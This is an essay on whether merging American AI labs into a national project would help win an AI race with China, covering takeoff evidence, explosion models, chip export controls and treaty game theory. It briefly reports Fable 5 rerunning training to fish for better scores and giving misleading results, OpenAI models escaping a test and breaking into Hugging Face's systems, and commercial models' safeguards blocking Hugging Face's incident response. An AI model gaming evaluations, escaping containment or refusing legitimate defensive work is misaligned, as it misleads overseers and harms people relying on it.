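The strongest recent evidence for a takeoff soon comes from METR, an evaluator that Anthropic gave access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the speedup to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further speedup. Its team had not expected much acceleration.

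According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders cannot check it. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. The acceleration is visible only when the unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz, who finds the conclusion unsurprising, concedes that the public models alone could support a different story, in which progress jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace.

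METR's estimate also matters for the break-even model. If Anthropic's pace is now 2 and the Chinese labs are still at 1, the American lead is growing by a month every month without any merger, five times as fast as it grows with the merger in the example. Yet the best downloadable Chinese model was only about three months behind in early December. Either Chinese labs have sped up too, perhaps by learning from American models, or much of the American lead is in models that nobody outside the companies can test. A government would need to know which explanation is right before deciding whether to merge its labs.

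The METR assessment led the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to move its forecasts earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI itself has sped up progress to 1.7 times its past rate. Even their most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

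Those dates are two to about 18 months away. With the example's numbers, a merger that started now would not break even for any of these dates if takeoff begins with such a system.

#### Evidence that AI still needs people

Other tests suggest that AI cannot yet run the whole research process. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that neither had seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results.

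By a generous count, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. This fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for slower training and excluded gains outside the task's scope. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably memorized the paper did better but still could not match the human method, so the models had trouble both finding an idea and carrying it out.

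This was one task, and Owen and Bye stress that models have improved exceptionally fast. But the misleading reports matter for takeoff speed because people had to check every result. A lab cannot let AI do research at many times human speed if it has to wait for people to check the findings.

Measurements also disagree on how long a task AI can finish. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's tests with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths are 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The gap widened between June and October. Real work is messier than a test, and some of it has no clear endpoint that a computer can check.

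METR's estimate and these weaker results can both be right, because AI can double the pace of a lab whose staff still choose the questions and catch the mistakes. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes roughly this arrangement, in which people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and says that progress could slow down as well as speed up. A takeoff lasting weeks would require AI to take over these human jobs too. Progress there may be harder because, as Newsroom America notes, the training method behind recent gains in coding and math works less well where success is hard to define, as in choosing a research direction.

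### Would the speedup feed on itself?

Even full automation of AI research might not cause an intelligence explosion. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labor, more labor produces more research, and more research produces better models. He thinks the METR assessment shows that the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The assessment also rules out the view that a shortage of chips makes extra labor nearly useless, since labor has already doubled the pace. But chips could become a bottleneck later, and some methods may only work at scales that no lab has yet reached. Without an explosion, he expects automation to speed up progress by a factor of two to three.

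In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to calculate the odds of such an explosion. In this model, AI must become able to do more of the tasks in research and also do more research with each chip. If AI does nine-tenths of the tasks almost instantly, the people doing the last tenth still limit the pace of research. If AI can do every task but does no more with each chip, a fixed stock of chips provides the same amount of labor, spread over more tasks.

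Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of improvement. For efficiency, the return is the number of times the supply of automated labor doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For capability, it is the number of times the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks doubles. When both returns are above one, each round of research more than pays for the next and progress accelerates. The estimates are:

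| Kind of improvement | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The result depended mainly on how fast efficiency is improving. The share of simulations with an explosion rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of improvement differ tenfold.

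Tadepalli's conditions for an explosion do not include the number of chips or researchers, so under this model merging American labs could bring an explosion forward but could not cause one that was otherwise impossible. However, the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and for training new systems, which are the main reason to pool compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that the bottleneck argument assumes researchers and chips cannot easily replace each other. If that is true, pooling would speed up the merged project more, but takeoff would also be slower, so the merger would again increase the lead most when a lead was least valuable.

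Many of the usual models make the rate of improvement proportional to ability raised to some power. If the power is even slightly above one, ability rises toward infinity by a fixed date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on the chosen equation. If the rate is instead ability multiplied by its logarithm, growth is still faster than exponential, but ability remains finite at every date.

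Ord also argues that growth can become vertical only if generation time, the time AI needs to produce its successor, shrinks toward zero. If every new system takes at least a few weeks to train and test, the most explosive phase will probably end when developers can no longer shorten the cycle. A lead can also be measured in generations. A country six months ahead is two generations ahead if each takes three months, but 26 ahead if each takes a week.

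Ord considers an explosion unlikely but possible. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. METR's November findings, which came after the interview, should make early automation seem more likely, but they are weaker evidence about what would follow it. The current evidence therefore leaves all three of the following cases open.

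### A takeoff of weeks or months

If a takeoff lasts only weeks or months, the lead at its start largely determines who wins. In the example, a merger six months before takeoff leaves the United States with a lead of 4.2 months, and a merger a year before leaves it with 5.4, compared with seven if it does nothing. China might have too little time to respond, but even if its pace stays at 1, the merger needs 13 months to bring the US lead back to seven.

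A merger during the takeoff would set the project back much further. In a four-month standstill, the project would lose four months of ordinary progress if research moved at its old pace, eight if AI had doubled that pace, and 40 if AI had raised it tenfold. A president who waited for proof that an explosion had begun would stop the project when a pause would lose the most progress.

The government could lose less time by sending the other labs' chips to the leading lab and leaving that lab's staff, software and managers in place, much as the American government does in one ending of *AI 2027*. If this delayed work by half a month and raised the pace to only 1.2, it would make up the lost time in five months. It would also end most domestic competition, since the other labs could no longer train frontier models. So when time is short, the government has good reason to take control of chips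 and security, but little reason to combine research teams.

### A takeoff of one to three years

A takeoff this long gives a merged project time to recover, because *T* can include much of the takeoff itself. It also gives China time to react. The table keeps the other numbers from the example and changes only China's pace:

| China's pace | Lead after 1 year | Lead after 2 years | Lead after 3 years |
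|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 13.8 |
| 1.1 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| 1.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

If China barely responds, the United States doubles its lead in three years. If China's response helps China slightly more than the merger helps the United States, China catches up. The US merger could therefore produce either one dominant state or two evenly matched projects, depending on how China responds.

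China could raise its pace by pooling chips, spending more or stealing more. Lifland and colleagues expect that if the United States trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights. A successful theft would give China several months of progress at once, a larger effect than raising *r* by a tenth or two. But good security and tighter chip controls could hold *r* down, and a government can impose both without a merger. If these measures alone lowered China's pace from 1 to 0.9, the American lead would grow from seven months to 9.4 in two years, more than the 7.8 months that the merger produces.

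The merger is most likely to succeed in this case, but only if the US government can hide what the project achieves or limit China's response. China would also have enough time to consider sabotage.

### A takeoff over a decade

Over ten years, the formula gives the United States a 27-month lead. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, a 27-month lead would equal about 22 years of progress at the old pace, close to the 30 years that Kokotajlo thought would have been decisive in the past.

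But the formula assumes that the merged project stays faster for the whole decade. If its gain from pooling runs out after two years and China continues at a speed of 1.1, the lead peaks at 7.8 months and disappears eight and a half years after the merger. If China's extra speed is also temporary, the lead stays at 7.8 months, less than one month more than the United States would have had without a merger.

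The starting advantages would also change over a decade. Forethought sees a substantial possibility that China will be ahead if AI research is automated around 2035, especially if it can make its own advanced chips by then. If automation comes around 2045, Forethought considers the two countries about equally likely to lead. An intelligence explosion that late may depend more on producing chips than on improving software, and China may be better at expanding factories quickly. Forethought adds that new companies may have overtaken today's leading labs by 2035. A merger now would make it harder for new companies to overtake them, because it would give the labs leading in 2026 control of the country's chips.

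#### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

The AI industry can also become concentrated without a national project. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sorts possible futures into five scenarios with two endings each, based on whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates development or many compete.

In the "Plateau" scenario, progress is gradual and many developers compete. Developers run short of good training data, investors withdraw, and smaller models spread widely. American and Chinese officials stop expecting AI to give either country a decisive military advantage. In one ending, the leading lab makes a breakthrough, but rivals hire away its researchers, and a company that publishes its weights has a comparable model four months later. In the "Big AI" scenario, a few American companies gain control of the market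 after investors demand closed models and the government moves to restrict open ones. China falls behind because it lacks hardware. One ending is about what would happen if a handful of firms became too powerful for governments to challenge.

In the "Plateau" scenario, capabilities level off by late 2026, which fits poorly with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. The "Big AI" scenario is more useful here because the American industry is concentrated and America leads without nationalization. If the government nationalized the companies in that scenario, it would gain power over them, but the lead over China would still come from the hardware shortage.

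Under CFG's categories, a slow takeoff could leave two national projects, each centralized within its own country but still competing with the other. If neither could gain a decisive lead over ten years, the mergers would have ended competition among companies but not between the two states.

### What MIRI's "US National Project" would need

A longer lead would solve only one of a national project's problems. In Barnett and Scher's "US National Project" scenario, which draws on Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the US government races to build advanced AI and take sole control of its development worldwide. They list seven things it would have to do:

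- keep its lead over other countries
- keep advanced AI away from terrorists
- avoid war
- overcome any limits in hardware or software
- avoid building AI that escapes human control
- turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage
- prevent an authoritarian takeover of the project or the government

The break-even model covers only the lead, and Barnett and Scher treat how to measure that lead as an open research question. To use invented numbers, if the project had a 90% chance of managing each of the seven independently, it would have a 48% chance of managing them all, or 21% at 80% each. But the chances are linked, and takeoff speed affects them in different directions. A fast takeoff would make it easier to turn a short lead into dominance, but would leave less time to notice that the AI was pursuing the wrong goals. A slow one would allow more testing, but would give rivals longer to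 catch up or attack.

Barnett and Scher compare a national project with leaving private labs under light regulation. They think a national project would reduce the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models. They also think it would raise the risks of war and of permanent rule by a harmful regime from medium to high. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases, so they also ask how a national project could recognize that its strategy had become too dangerous and switch to a safer one.

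## Could a state win slowly, by keeping its technology from spreading?

A state might win this way, but only if its economy grew faster and faster and its government kept new technology from reaching other countries. Tom Davidson makes this argument, which he calls speculative, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A country that produced nearly all of the world's output could have a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Since this could happen over years, even a slow takeoff might leave one dominant state.

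### How a larger economy could pull away

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, by about the same percentage each year. If two countries both grow at 3%, the one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on building more AI and robot workers, who would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Growth would become superexponential, meaning the growth rate would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

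He illustrates the idea with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is the time in years and *k* sets the speed. The growth rate always equals *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with an output of 100 and another with 50, and *k* is 0.0003. The larger country then starts at 3% growth and the smaller at 1.5%:

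| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share | Its share if both grew 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 143 | 59 | 71% | 67% |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 78% | 67% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 92% | 67% |
| 33 | 10,000 | 99 | 99% | 67% |

Four months later, the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so the equation can describe only part of a real takeoff. The smaller country follows the same path 33 years behind. The larger country's lead in time stays constant while the gap in output grows, like the distance between Kokotajlo's two cars.

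The United States produces about 25% of world output and China about 20%. At 3% growth, that difference puts the United States roughly seven and a half years ahead. If it were still that many years ahead when output was doubling every two years, its economy would be about 14 times as large as China's. This lead is much longer than the few months between the two countries' AI models because it is measured across whole economies.

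### More than half of world output

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with each other grow together. If the United States, with 25% of world output, tried to grow without trading partners, the countries producing the other 75% could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

He thinks the United States could get there through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output also grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise to about 70%. The same increase would give China two-thirds of world output. This is arithmetically possible, but Britain's rise took four centuries and its share never came near half.

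Britain also tried to keep its technology at home and failed. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce 50.5% of world output, so a bloc of them would not have to wait for its share to grow past half. It would fall below half if it lost Canada.

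No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. An economy growing at 3% a year would need 37 years to recover, but one that doubled every year would need only 19 months. A fast-growing leader might therefore accept the loss. Davidson thinks it more likely that the leader would reduce trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

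Suppliers can also retaliate long before that. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical materials. In October 2025, China announced that magnets made anywhere in the world would need a Chinese license if they contained at least 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths. A month later, the United States suspended an expansion of its own export restrictions for a year, and China suspended the rare-earth controls in exchange (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). Rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years to develop, so the United States will probably remain exposed to this pressure into the 2030s.

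### Why companies would give the lead away

Davidson is least certain about diffusion. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. AI methods can spread even without theft or distillation. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Buyers can also take apart a chip or a robot to learn how it works.

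Ordinary trade would spread the technology further. If the United States had the best AI, it would have plenty of mental labor, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would still be abroad. American companies could earn a great deal by having their AI teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. Germany would then have robots that could build more robots.

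In a hypothetical example, the United States produces 60 units of output and the rest of the world produces 40. Selling American technology abroad raises American output by 2 and everyone else's by 6. Both sides are richer, but the American share of world output falls from 60% to about 57%. An American company has no reason to care about the national share, and if it refuses to sell, a competitor probably will.

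A government could ban such sales, or charge buyers for what the rest of the world learns from them. State control matters most to Davidson's argument here. A ban would reduce the companies' revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors. Many Americans would also oppose making most countries poorer, including democracies friendly to the United States. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might impose a ban anyway, or a bloc led by the United States might impose one on authoritarian countries.

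Merging the labs would not be enough. In a later discussion of the essay, Davidson pointed out that a single American project that sold AI to other businesses would still profit from selling it to German companies, even if they used it to copy American products. A project that developed the products itself would have more reason to refuse to sell to them. So the effect of a merger depends on what the project sells and whether the government is willing to give up the income.

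#### Would the winning bloc hold together?

The last objection Davidson considers is that outgrowing the rest of the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 out of 100 equally rich people formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of them could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that members might take the risk, share an ideology that holds them together, or use AI to make binding commitments. A single country would have less to fear, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. The United States would therefore face less of this problem alone than with allies, but alone it would start with only 25% of the world economy.

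Even a country with nearly all the world's output might not dominate a nuclear power. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, objected that the American economy is already 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. A much richer country might eventually develop the means to disarm its rivals, but then its dominance would depend on weapons as well as growth.

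### Could a head start of months be enough?

Kokotajlo disagreed that preventing diffusion would take a large, coordinated effort. He repeated that copying may not speed up as much as research does, so a new product could be obsolete before foreign engineers, working at human speed, had learned to make it. Secrets would also be easier to keep once AIs did the research, because no human employee would know enough to leak anything important and no human spy could join the team. He thought even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

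Davidson answered that the other countries would have powerful AI too, either their own or bought from the leader. He saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying, since people copying a technology start with clues. He also suspected that companies spread more technology by selling and publishing than they lose to spies.

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed less once they compared assumptions. Kokotajlo assumed that only the leader had superintelligence. Davidson accepted that, at the speeds in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. Followers might then be too slow to copy anything useful. But he expected them to get equally good AI once the leader's software stopped improving so quickly. If building robots and factories took many more years, followers would still have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected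 the industrial boom to start before the software boom ended.

The speed of physical growth therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the United States starts with 25% of world output and grows while everyone else stands still. It has to triple its output to reach half:

| Head start | Slowest doubling time that would be enough |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.8 months |
| 15 months | 9.5 months |
| 19 months | 12 months |

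In his essay, Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, a six-month lead is far too short, and even 15 months, near the top of the range for pooling, is not enough. He later thought faster doubling was more plausible, because the leader's AI might be far beyond AGI by the time it began large-scale building. But he also noted that a supplier such as ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up instead.

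### The record of the chip controls

US chip export controls are the closest example of a government blocking sales to hold back a rival's AI. They have kept China short of compute. Rhodium Group calculates that American companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centers in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that a lack of compute was China's main disadvantage and the cause of its gaps in talent and models.

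The American lead in models has not grown to match. Rhodium Group attributes this to better algorithms in China, as well as smuggled chips, distillation and computing power rented abroad. Controls on one product did not stop China from making progress in other ways.

The US government has also changed its export controls repeatedly. A rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled the weights of advanced closed models as well as chips, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), but the government never enforced it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its policy on Nvidia's H200. It began reviewing sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would deny them, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that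 the change followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25.

On November 16 the department tightened the rules again. Data centers anywhere now need a license to provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

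U.S. officials have disagreed about chip exports to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the department's export bureau pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China. Nationalizing the AI labs would not settle such disputes, because Nvidia would still want to sell chips and officials would still disagree about how much to risk harming relations with China.

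China has meanwhile turned away some chips it could have had. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. An H200 has about as much raw computing power as an H100, so these chips had more than seven times the estimated capacity of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. The Chinese government wants to depend less on American technology, even though its companies are short of compute. A follower that makes this choice gives up some benefits of diffusion now so that later American controls will be less effective.

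### What excluded countries could use instead

If the United States stopped selling its best AI, other countries could turn to China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No government can withdraw a copy someone has already downloaded, and the Fable 5 shutdown in June 2026 made this advantage obvious. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the United States, including Chinese ones. *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (Axios, 2026) reports that Saif Khan, a former US official, predicted that much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin".

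Chinese models were already popular before the shutdown, so tighter control explains only part of their appeal. Rhodium Group finds that they accounted for 41% of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, compared with 31% for American ones. Price is an obvious reason. Gordon reports that Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens (pieces of text), while DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48.

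Safeguards on American models can push users the same way. When OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face first tried to use commercial models to respond, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then contained the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it ran on its own machines.

But the shutdown did not start a general move to Chinese technology. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* describes businesses that oppose giving up American technology because they think isolation would be inefficient. Other customers may choose the French company Mistral or the Canadian company Cohere, and South Korea is funding its own models. Chinese companies may also release their models less freely. Rhodium Group notes that free downloads bring in little money, that some developers have begun to demand separate agreements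 from large commercial users, and that Beijing may worry about releasing dangerous abilities.

Even a modest shift could matter for Davidson's argument, because his American-led bloc has little margin. If a ban on sales drove away the European Union, which produces 15% of world output, the bloc's share would fall to about 35%. If the United States kept selling to Europe, it would have to trust every European government and company to keep the technology from reaching China.

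## Would one project per country make an agreement easier?

An agreement between the United States and China would be easier to negotiate if each country had a single AI project. But it might also be harder to verify, because state projects keep secrets, and less attractive, because they serve armed forces. Much depends on whether each government would prefer to hold back if it knew the other would.

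### The case for two projects

Ten companies form 45 pairs in which each side may worry that the other will break an agreement, while two national projects form only one. Suppose each party has an independent 90% chance of complying. The chance that all nine of a company's rivals comply is then 39%, compared with 90% for a national project's single rival.

A merged project also makes it clearer who can make promises. If the US president agreed to stop training models above a certain size, with separate labs, officials would need legal power over every lab, and a lab could sue, as Anthropic has. In a state project, the president could give the order directly. The next president could still withdraw the order, so the promise would be easier to carry out but might not last longer.

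Inspectors would also have fewer training sites to visit. But most AI chips run ordinary services, and either government could secretly divert some of them to training, so an agreement would have to cover the data centers running those services as well.

Governments could get some of these benefits without merging their labs. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes that each country regulate its own labs while an international agency checks the regulators. Only countries that passed could import advanced chips. Auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late response would suggest that a chip was busy with an unreported training run. This would let auditors learn whether a chip was in use without seeing what it was computing.

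Belfield thinks AI suits this kind of control because many of the steps in making chips have only one to three companies that carry them out, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under export control has six to 59 manufacturers. The weak point is China's incentive to join. Its government has recently turned away American chips it could have had, so a promise of imports may not persuade it to accept inspections.

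### Waltz's argument about two powers

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known argument that two great powers are more stable than several, first in a 1964 article and then in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). With several powers, each has to guess who will side with whom, and a wrong guess can start a major war. With two, each knows where the main threat comes from and can respond by building up its own strength instead of relying on allies. Waltz accepted that two powers tend to overreact to each other, but he considered this less dangerous than miscalculation because overreaction usually leads to extra spending and small wars.

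Waltz's theory gives no direct reason to nationalize AI, since merging companies does not change the number of great powers, but his idea that fewer actors leave less room for misjudgment still applies. He used "stability" to mean only that the two-power system would last and that the powers would avoid a major war. They could still race, as they did with nuclear weapons. If racing to build AI can itself cause a catastrophe, avoiding war is not enough to prevent one.

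The main reply to Waltz is that nuclear weapons kept the peace, regardless of the number of powers. The Cold War's two-power system and the nuclear age began together, so it is hard to separate their effects, and Waltz later attributed much of the peace to nuclear weapons. This matters because advanced AI might weaken nuclear deterrence while leaving two powers in place.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that two-power systems can be especially dangerous when one power is declining, because that power has only one rival to defeat. If an American project pulled ahead, the Chinese government might see itself in that position.

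### How state control could get in the way

Belfield points out that a national project can hide the start of a large training run more easily than a project shared between countries. Secrecy also contributes to false alarms, as it did during the Cold War, when Americans feared a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Those fears encouraged the arms race. Rivals can at least test the models that private labs sell.

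Military ownership would raise the stakes of falling behind, because a country may fear an attack if its rival's army controls the best AI, whereas a company that falls behind loses customers. Inspections would also mean letting an adversary into a military site. Even limited sharing is already difficult. The Cairo Review describes any proposal to give China a defensive version of Anthropic's Mythos model as politically toxic in Washington, because critics would see it as help for Chinese cyber espionage.

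Hadshar and Davidson's warning that a project created to beat China would be hard to pause already has some support. *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, a ChinaTechNews report, reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, even as he agreed with Xi on an alert system for AI incidents. He took that position without a national project, which would also give him a budget, a staff and a public promise of victory to defend.

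### Two kinds of dilemma

Whether an agreement could hold depends on which dilemma the countries face. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the rival does. In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, each country would rather hold back if the other does. The numbers below are invented and show what one country gets:

| What the countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
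|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country gains one point by racing whether or not its rival races, so knowing the rival's plans doesn't give it a reason to hold back. An agreement needs penalties large enough to outweigh that gain. In the trust dilemma, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections and a record of kept promises could be enough for an agreement, because neither country wants to cheat if the other complies.

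The earlier example of ten companies shows how much the number of parties can matter. If one defector is enough to spoil the agreement for everyone else, this trust dilemma requires a 50% chance of full compliance. The chance is 39% with ten companies and 90% with two state projects. But if secrecy cut each state project's confidence in the other from 90% to 40%, the merger would lose its advantage. And if military control made racing alone worth 5 instead of 3, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

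### When self-interest favors a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a country's own interests. Opponents often assume that it cannot, pointing out that the United States would give China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone. That is an argument against a one-sided pause, but both countries might still prefer to stop together. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025.

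In the model, a leader and a follower each choose once between racing and pausing. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure loosely based on surveys of researchers, while a country that pauses and wins has no such risk. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both countries suffer a loss of *C*, which can be greater than 1 because a catastrophe may be worse than victory is good.

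Each country's chance of winning depends on the leader's advantage in ability and on σ, the uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes. A country will pause in response to a pause if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*^(−(1 − *s*)/σ))*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1

Here *s*, the safety of racing, is 0.85, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Suppose the countries are evenly matched, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. Racing alone would raise a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but it is not worth the danger if *C* is at least 1.6. A country would need to be much more fearful to pause while the other races, with *C* at 8.9 or higher. Between those values, the countries are in a trust dilemma.

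The same formulas give these results for different leads:

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8–4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4–3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A larger lead makes the follower harder to persuade to pause, because the follower has little chance of winning if it is careful. The lowest *C* at which both might pause rises from 1.6 to 3.6. But a leader that is far ahead is more willing to pause without waiting for the follower. An American merger that widened the lead could therefore make the US government more willing to slow down and the Chinese government less willing.

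The winner's advantage, *W*, also matters. If military ownership raised it from 0.7 to 1 between evenly matched countries, the *C* needed for a joint pause would double from 0.8 to 1.6. Greater uncertainty makes restraint easier, because cutting corners then improves a country's chances less. With *W* still at 1, doubling σ to 0.2 would bring the required *C* back down to about 0.8.

A country that pauses in this model can still win, so the choice between pausing and racing is closer to one between careful and hasty development than to one about stopping all work. The model also gives countries no way to detect cheating and start racing again, and it assumes that the race ends when one of them wins. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder, which supports keeping the number of parties small, but they have not yet tested that expectation in their model.

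They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing public letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. Much of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and Trump has since revoked the 2023 executive order they mention. A moratorium requires both governments to put *C* high enough. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, but that is weak evidence of how its leaders would weigh a catastrophe against an American victory.

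### Alternatives to rival national projects

#### An international project

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill drafts a treaty for a shared project. Members would get votes according to how much they invest, as they did in Intelsat, the consortium that built an international satellite network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban other frontier training runs in their countries.

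The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other founders 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. The US government could pass ordinary decisions alone and block major ones, which need two-thirds of the votes. China could join, but even if it bought the whole 23%, it could not block a major decision by itself.

Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the founders' leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. MacAskill doubts that the US government would accept those switches. He suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. He has also become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because he now expects a less dramatic intelligence explosion.

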